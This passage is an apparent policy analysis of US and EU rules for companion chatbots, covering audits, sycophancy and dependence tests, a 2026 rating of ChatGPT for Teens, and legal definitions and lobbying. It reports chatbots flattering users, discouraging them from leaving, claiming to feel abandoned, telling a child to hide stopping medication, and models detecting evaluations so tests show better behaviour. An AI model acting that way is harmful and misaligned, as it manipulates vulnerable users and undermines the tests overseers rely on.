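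Retention targets show what managers want from their staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents about Meta's project to train chatbots to message users first, which aimed to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A company can have such a target and still treat its users well, so an auditor would ask whether anyone had the authority to reject a feature that met the target but made distressed users stay longer.

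An auditor can test a chatbot in long simulated conversations, with another model playing the user over hundreds of messages. The auditor tracks whether the chatbot agrees with the user more over time, drops its safeguards or discourages the user from leaving. The auditor then checks usage logs to see whether the same happens in real conversations. The logs could show, for instance, how often teenagers left after a break reminder.

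Adam's Law may not cover much of this, because it doesn't forbid companies from pursuing engagement. An operator could therefore argue that its experiments and targets are irrelevant to compliance. But the operator must take reasonable measures against disproportionate praise and against encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. An auditor could reasonably reply that those measures are hard to judge without knowing whether the training rewarded the same behaviour.

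### Published tests of chatbots' behaviour

Auditors could borrow many published tests, but the headline figures can mislead. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted any change of answer as sycophancy. It reported a rate of 58%, but in about three-quarters of those cases the chatbot corrected a wrong answer. The chatbots replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 15% of all cases, which is closer to what most people mean by sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 49% more endorsement than humans measures something else, so auditors cannot rank chatbots by comparing percentages from different studies.

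Tests of dependence usually measure whether a chatbot invites attachment, because a test without real users can't show whether anyone becomes attached. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite's *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts, based partly on what people have written about their AI companions, and sorts each reply by whether it reinforces companionship, keeps a boundary or does neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that kept a boundary in all four models tested, though the models differed considerably. A reply that reinforces companionship may also be kind, so a high share of such replies isn't proof of harm.

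McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk rating, but they didn't reliably distinguish between intermediate risk levels. In a wider test that November, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory found that four leading chatbots had improved on explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

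### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed public test of a product for minors is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, mostly on accounts registered to teenagers, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version in August and half after. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help.

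| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The 3-point fall in referrals of any kind could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, as is the rate after launch, when ChatGPT missed about one in four warranted referrals. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some resource 88% of the time, below the institute's 95% threshold. It generally refused to give methods of self-harm or engage in sexual role-play, and the clinicians thought much of its advice was sound.

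Before launch, nearly all the replies to these 201 prompts contained a question. After launch only 13% did, so the chatbot had mostly stopped asking teenagers whether they were safe. It still invited them to keep talking. When told that friends thought the user talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Testers saw two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts. During a simulated psychotic episode, the product interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. If OpenAI uses such answers in training, it may be learning preferences from people who have lost touch with reality.

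OpenAI disputes the findings, and its strongest objection concerns parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and no linked parent got an alert. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. The institute then found that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI says they need, and others for longer. It didn't say how many were in each group, so the test is weaker evidence than it first appeared, but the accounts linked for long enough produced no alerts either.

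The age test has a similar weakness. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said they were 13, yet ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its system can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, so the testers may have stopped too early. But a child who has plainly said she is 13 shouldn't have to wait two weeks for full protection.

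OpenAI also said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the same period. Both this and the institute's result could be true. OpenAI may have shown more hotlines because more teenagers raised the subject, or because it showed them in conversations that didn't need one. The testers found some unneeded referrals, including in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, where the experts thought a referral was unnecessary. Neither side's published figures can settle the matter, but an auditor with access to the logs could do so by checking a random sample of real crisis conversations.

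The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the differences, and that it didn't measure how often its scorers agreed. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it rates, as ABC News notes, but the funding evidently didn't soften its verdict in this case.

### What a clean test can show

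Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent test conversations about suicide and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but can't rule out a rate just under that.

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. The last column below multiplies the result by 1.2 million, OpenAI's 2025 estimate of how many people show signs of suicidal planning each week, and assumes each person has one such conversation.

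| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Dangerous replies a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor who copied McBain and colleagues' design would get 3,000 replies from each chatbot, but to only 30 questions. If failures depend mostly on how the user words the message, the auditor has run closer to 30 independent tests, and even with no failures, a failure rate of nearly 1 in 10 would remain plausible.

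The tests also have to resemble real use, including its long conversations. Even then, models can sometimes tell they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. An auditor who writes artificial prompts may therefore see better behaviour than users do.

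Large operators could afford much better tests. Running 300,000 simulated conversations of 200 messages each would take 60 million replies from the chatbot. At an illustrative price of one cent per reply, this would cost $600,000, a small sum for any company above the $500 million threshold. Judging the replies would cost more, because another model would have to read them all and clinicians would have to check a sample of its judgements. Using a random sample of real conversations would avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but strangers would then read people's private messages, including those written in crisis. Removing names helps, but other details in a long conversation can still identify the person.

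### Experience under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines their compliance with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing. The companies published the first reports in late 2024. Most of these companies run social networks, online shops or search engines rather than chatbots.

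Critics object that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Accounting is a cautionary example because EY, which audited Google and Meta in the first round, had approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion was found to be missing in 2020. Defenders reply that somebody has to pay for audits, and that rules can reduce the risk. The EU's rules bar a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold the platform related services in the past year, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. AB 1405 has no such limit on consecutive years. A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and billing the operator.

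Europe requires much more disclosure than California. Platforms there must publish the audit report itself, with confidential information redacted, and a plan for dealing with the auditor's recommendations. Vetted researchers can also apply for internal data. Companies argue that publication makes staff less candid with auditors and helps people who want to sue or evade the safeguards. This argument has some merit, since a published threshold for crisis alerts would help a teenager avoid triggering one. But that justifies only removing the threshold from the report, and the European reports show that companies can publish much more than a high-level summary.

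The lack of standards is the hardest problem to fix. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable" and "proportionate" measures, and auditors have relied partly on the companies' own definitions and benchmarks to interpret those words. A company can therefore pass by meeting a target it set. The overall audit opinions aren't very informative either, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

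Regulators can still investigate engagement design when auditors don't. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scrolling and push notifications, broke the Digital Services Act. It said TikTok had given too little weight to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent in the app at night. The Commission based this view on its own investigation, which used TikTok's risk assessments and its internal data and documents. An audit can help a regulator decide what to investigate, but California has made that difficult by giving the attorney general only the operator's summary.

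Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. She described AB 1405 and SB 813, a law signed the same day that sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, as a small step towards a uniform standard. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but it is doubtful that any exist for sycophancy and emotional dependence.

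Until somebody with authority sets a standard, two competent auditors could examine the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions. In the argument over ChatGPT for Teens, the institute treated a teenager's ability to leave parent-set Study Hours as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made them flexible. The institute also expects a crisis referral 95% of the time, but Adam's Law gives no figure.

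## Arguments for and against a separate legal category

An auditor can't say whether an operator meets its duties until somebody has decided that those duties apply to its chatbot. Many of the new laws cover only "companion" chatbots, and states define that category differently.

### Capability, function or purpose

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots based on what they can do. It covers a system that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Adam's Law uses the same definition. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the chatbot doesn't have to be designed for this purpose. The law probably applies if the chatbot can hold a conversation and a user can prompt it to seem human. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* predicts that more chatbots will meet the definition as they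 become more capable, so the category can grow without new legislation.

New York's 2026 law, S9051B, bases its scope on how a product works and, with a few narrow exemptions, covers almost any generative AI that people can converse with.

New York's 2025 law, which is still in force, applies to systems based on their purpose. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

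No court seems to have applied these definitions yet, but their wording suggests how they would treat six common products.

| Product | California (capability) | New York 2026 (function) | New York 2025 (purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Probably covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Role-play app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Homework tutor | Covered if it can also keep up a relationship | Covered, unless it counts as research help and can't discuss anything else | Probably not covered |
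| Talking toy that uses generative AI | Covered if it sustains a relationship | Covered | Covered if its maker designed it as a friend |
| Game character | Exempt if it can discuss only the game | Covered if generative AI writes its lines | Usually not covered |
| Customer service bot | Exempt if that is its only use | Exempt if it can't discuss anything else | Exempt |

Whether a separate category covers general assistants matters most. Adam Raine allegedly began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered the chatbot he confided in. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots and notes that Sam Altman has said ChatGPT can "act like a friend". Under a test based on marketing, that remark could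 decide a case, while a company with the same product whose chief executive had said nothing similar would avoid the law. Legislative staff sometimes confuse the tests. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, which the statute doesn't require.

A homework tutor that remembers a pupil's name and chats about her weekend could legally count as a companion chatbot in California. Adam's Law exempts universities that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but not schools or companies that sell tutoring apps to fourteen-year-olds.

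California exempts a voice-activated speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. A talking bear that a child confides in every night would fail both conditions, but some legislators still want separate rules for toys. By late August 2026, one such bill had passed one chamber in California and another had passed both chambers in New York, according to Gluck and Fryc.

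New York exempts customer service bots only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Engineers can train an airline's bot to decline to discuss a break-up, but a determined customer can often get a language model to stray. Read literally, the exemption would protect few bots built on these models, much as AB 1064's phrase "foreseeably capable" would have banned almost every companion chatbot. California's wording is more likely to exempt the airline's bot. But Washington's definition is similar to California's, and Zweifel-Keegan warns that chatbots used to build brand loyalty may come to count as "companion" chatbots under Washington's law.

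A capability test protects users best, because people confide in chatbots regardless of how the products are advertised. But it gives engineers little guidance, since "social needs" could include anything from casual conversation to a committed relationship. A purpose test is easier to follow, but companies can also evade it much more easily.

### AI therapy laws

Several states have separate laws on AI therapy, which regulate a professional service rather than a relationship. Illinois banned unlicensed therapy chatbots in August 2025. Utah's HB 452 is milder. It requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to make disclosures and restricts advertising, but gives them a defence if they have a detailed safeguard policy, as MLex reported. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems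 from posing as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A chatbot that offers a ten-week course of treatment for depression is an obvious target for the therapy laws. One that listens to a widower every night and calls itself his friend is probably a companion rather than a therapist, even if he feels better for it. A company could try to avoid the therapy laws by calling its therapy chatbot a friend, but the chatbot would then be more likely to fall under the companion laws. Adam's Law partly overlaps with the therapy laws because it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

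### The argument for a category

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. These products simulate a relationship with the user.
2. A simulated relationship creates risks that search engines, books and social media don't.
3. General law deals with those risks too late or too vaguely.
4. Legislatures should therefore impose specific duties on these products.

Child safety groups are the main supporters of a separate legal category. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy all backed SB 1119, and the last called sycophancy "a curated design choice".

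Whether a product simulates a relationship depends partly on who is using it. A student might use an assistant only to check her chemistry, while someone else says goodnight to it. A category of products is an awkward way to capture this difference. Supporters of a separate category answer that the company supplies the features that encourage a relationship, such as emotional language and a memory of earlier chats. Research quoted in the privacy committee's analysis suggests that people respond emotionally to a companion even when they know it isn't a person. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports this reply, since the warmer versions of one model made people more attached. But California's definition could cover the cold versions too, if a user could get them to respond warmly.

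Sceptics also doubt that the risks are new. People could find suicide methods in books and on websites long before chatbots, and social media can surround a teenager with others who share her despair. The best reply is that a chatbot adapts to one person in private. The analysis quotes researchers from Oxford and two London universities who describe an "echo chamber of one", in which the chatbot reinforces a user's belief and the stronger belief shapes its next reply. A book can't do that, and in an online forum somebody may object. Parents have also told attorneys general that chatbots claimed to feel abandoned, and that one instructed a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and explained how to hide it. No court has tested those reports. The premise that chatbots pose new risks is fairly well supported for delusions and suicidal crises, but the month-long trials give it little support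 for ordinary loneliness.

The record on whether general law acts quickly enough is mixed. Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Her family sued in September 2025, and the company began barring minors from open-ended chats two months later. Defenders of general law can argue that lawsuits changed the product without a new statute. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings could set standards for the whole industry. Supporters of a separate category can point to the two years between Juliana's death and the change, and to the later settlement, which set no rule for other companies. Their complaint that general law is vague is weaker, because the new statutes also contain vague terms, such as "flattery".

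Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. If general law is too slow, a legislature could improve it, for instance by declaring chatbots to be products, or could write rules for particular features. Supporters of a separate category reply that some duties make sense only for products people confide in. A crisis protocol is sensible for a companion chatbot but has little use in a bot that reschedules parcel deliveries, and a separate category spares the delivery company the expense. This is a good argument for limiting some duties to certain products, but it doesn't show that every duty should cover the same products.

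### The case against

Google comes close to arguing that existing law is enough. It wants a new regulatory body for the most advanced AI and existing law for less capable systems in wide use, a proposal its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, discusses in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that this division steers lawmakers towards some harms and away from others. Google makes an exception for minors in *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, which asks for a federal law that would ban "gamified rewards" and require chatbots to disclaim sentience and direct users who mention self-harm to help.

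*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the digital rights group Public Knowledge, lists legal claims that are already available, including negligence, defective design and deceptive marketing. These work best after a serious physical injury or a false advertisement. They do much less for someone like Allan Brooks, who suffered a delusion but no physical injury.

Trade associations object mainly to scope. In June 2026, CCIA (2026), which represents technology and communications firms, argued along with the Business Council of New York State that an earlier draft of S9051B covered too many products. CCIA added that a ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could stop a chatbot from repeating basic public health advice. It also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would have excluded nearly all the teenagers whose deaths led to lawsuits.

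Cable and broadband companies made a similar complaint in California. Their association opposed a crisis-response bill because it used SB 243's definition, and asked for New York's instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026). At the time, in April, New York had only its narrower 2025 definition, but two months later its legislature passed one even broader than California's.

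A definition can also be too narrow. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 243 lost some of its supporters because late amendments exempted some smart speakers and video games.

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argues that risk assessments and audits are disproportionately expensive for small companies. For example, if compliance cost every company $300,000 a year, it would take 15% of revenue at a company that earns $2 million and 0.003% at one that earns $10 billion. California reduces the problem by delaying audits for smaller companies, but they must still assess risks, and New York's law has no exemption based on size. Reducing the requirements for small companies involves a trade-off, because a small companion app can be more dangerous to its users than a large company's assistant.

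A company might also respond to strict duties by refusing to talk to people who need support. A March 2026 survey by the health research group KFF found that one in six American adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used AI for advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the previous year (KQ2, 2026). Some bills would have required chatbots to refuse. California's AB 1988 would have required a chatbot to stop talking until a human moderator reviewed the conversation if it detected two credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others within 72 hours. The bill's sponsor, the mental health organisation Didi Hirsch, wanted to interrupt the user's rumination and encourage human contact. But if no moderator was free, for example at three in the morning, the user might have been left alone. The bill is now inactive, and the crisis protocols that California has enacted don't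 require chatbots to stop talking.

Companies also complain about inconsistent state laws. Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and by June 2026 eleven states had passed laws that *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes as "broadly similar". The enacted laws still differ on how often operators must remind users that they are talking to an AI. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for minors, while Washington, Georgia and Connecticut require one every hour. An operator can meet all of these requirements by reminding every user hourly. Differing definitions are a bigger problem, because a tutoring company may need a lawyer in each state to find out whether its product legally counts as a companion.

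Civil liberties groups such as EFF have different concerns, mainly about free speech and the loss of privacy from age checks. A narrower category would cover fewer products but would not address either concern.

### Lobbying over the boundary

Because the definition decides who has to comply, companies have tried hard to influence it. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that the technology industry had played a large part in drafting many state bills. Some became law in 2026 with language that exempts most of the most popular chatbots. NPR says bills in states including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry.

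Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described one such exemption in March. Bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled Oregon's new law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

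An exemption for embedded chatbots would cover a hotel website's booking assistant, but it would also cover a general chatbot that Google or Meta puts inside a search engine or a messaging app, where a teenager could have the same conversation as in a stand-alone app. If legislators wanted to exempt the booking assistant, they could limit the exemption to embedded chatbots that only discuss the host's business.

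Most of the six bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the law. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, feared "cementing the status quo" because legislators would believe they had fixed the problem. In Colorado, industry supported the chatbot safety bill and advocates opposed it. A Colorado General Assembly (2026) hearing summary shows that the advocacy group Blue Rising testified against the bill.

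Governors signed the bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's version, and Nebraska enacted a different bill. The exemptions in the final laws may differ from the March wording.

The lobbying sums that companies disclose are fairly small. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills* reports that in the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each disclosed spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying California's legislature, and CCIA disclosed $60,000. Those totals also cover many bills besides those on AI companions. But a lobbyist who supplies the wording of an exemption may achieve more than a much more expensive advertising campaign.

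### Federal pre-emption

Companies that dislike having different laws in different states would often prefer a single federal law. Under the rule of pre-emption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also choose to displace all state laws on a subject.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. It created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also threatens to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and urges Congress to block state rules, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. Roy Wyman, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, expected court battles over the order's wording.

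The order itself doesn't pre-empt any state law, because a president can't cancel a state statute by decree. Its child safety exception is in the section directing officials to draft a federal law, which shouldn't propose to override states' child safety protections. The exception doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over those protections. SB 243's crisis protocol is more exposed to challenge than Adam's Law because it also protects adults, so an opponent could argue that it isn't a child safety law.

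The administration's March 2026 guidelines for federal legislation support protections for children. By late August, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and a Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act. The House package, as Zweifel-Keegan described it in committee, would set a federal standard with AI disclosures, breaks after three hours of use and mental health safeguards. The Senate bill would require "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, so federal law doesn't currently displace the state chatbot statutes.

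The wording of any pre-emption clause in a federal law will matter at least as much as the duties the law imposes. California could keep its two-hour limit if the federal law set a minimum standard, but a mild federal rule about breaks could replace that limit if the law set a maximum. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a "mediocre or weak" federal law that pre-empted the states would be a "nonstarter".

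States can also scale back their AI laws without being pre-empted. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement of the state's general AI law after a lawsuit. News From The States reports that state senator Robert Rodriguez described a narrower replacement as a response to the Trump administration's approach. Yet Colorado enacted its chatbot law the same year, which suggests that politicians find laws about children easier to defend.

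### Rules for features in any product

Legislatures could avoid much of the argument over companion chatbots by regulating features wherever they appear. New York has partly done this by applying its list of unsafe features to nearly every chatbot. Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, says legislators wrote it with the state's attorney general.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which EPIC wrote with Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, would drop the companion category, treat all chatbots as products and protect users of every age. By February 2026, more than 70 organisations had endorsed it and legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 also asked for safeguards that don't depend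 on a companion category. They wanted companies to have procedures for recalling a dangerously sycophantic model and to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions.

Suppose a fitness app's AI coach tells a user it felt hurt when she skipped a week. In California, lawyers would first have to argue about whether the coach can sustain a relationship. A rule against simulated distress in any product would let them start with what the coach said.

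But the same rule would cover a language-learning app with no AI that sends a picture of a crying cartoon parrot to a user who has missed a lesson. That may be right if the objection is to companies making people feel guilty for profit. Still, the coach seems more worrying, because the user may have told it about her divorce. The harm a feature can do sometimes depends on how much the user trusts and confides in the product, so a legislature can't ignore the relationship entirely.

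A law could instead attach each duty to whatever makes it necessary. A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving could apply to every consumer app. A crisis protocol could apply to any chatbot that can discuss a user's feelings, even if it has no memory and never calls itself a friend. Limits on memory could apply only where a chatbot uses it for personal conversations, since a coding assistant that remembers someone's project is useful and mostly harmless.

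Regulating each feature separately would require more definitions, and companies would have to check each feature against them. But a badly drawn definition would do less damage. A homework tutor caught by one of these definitions might have to switch off its memory, whereas a tutor that counts as a companion in California also has to meet a two-hour daily limit, a risk assessment requirement and eventually an audit requirement.
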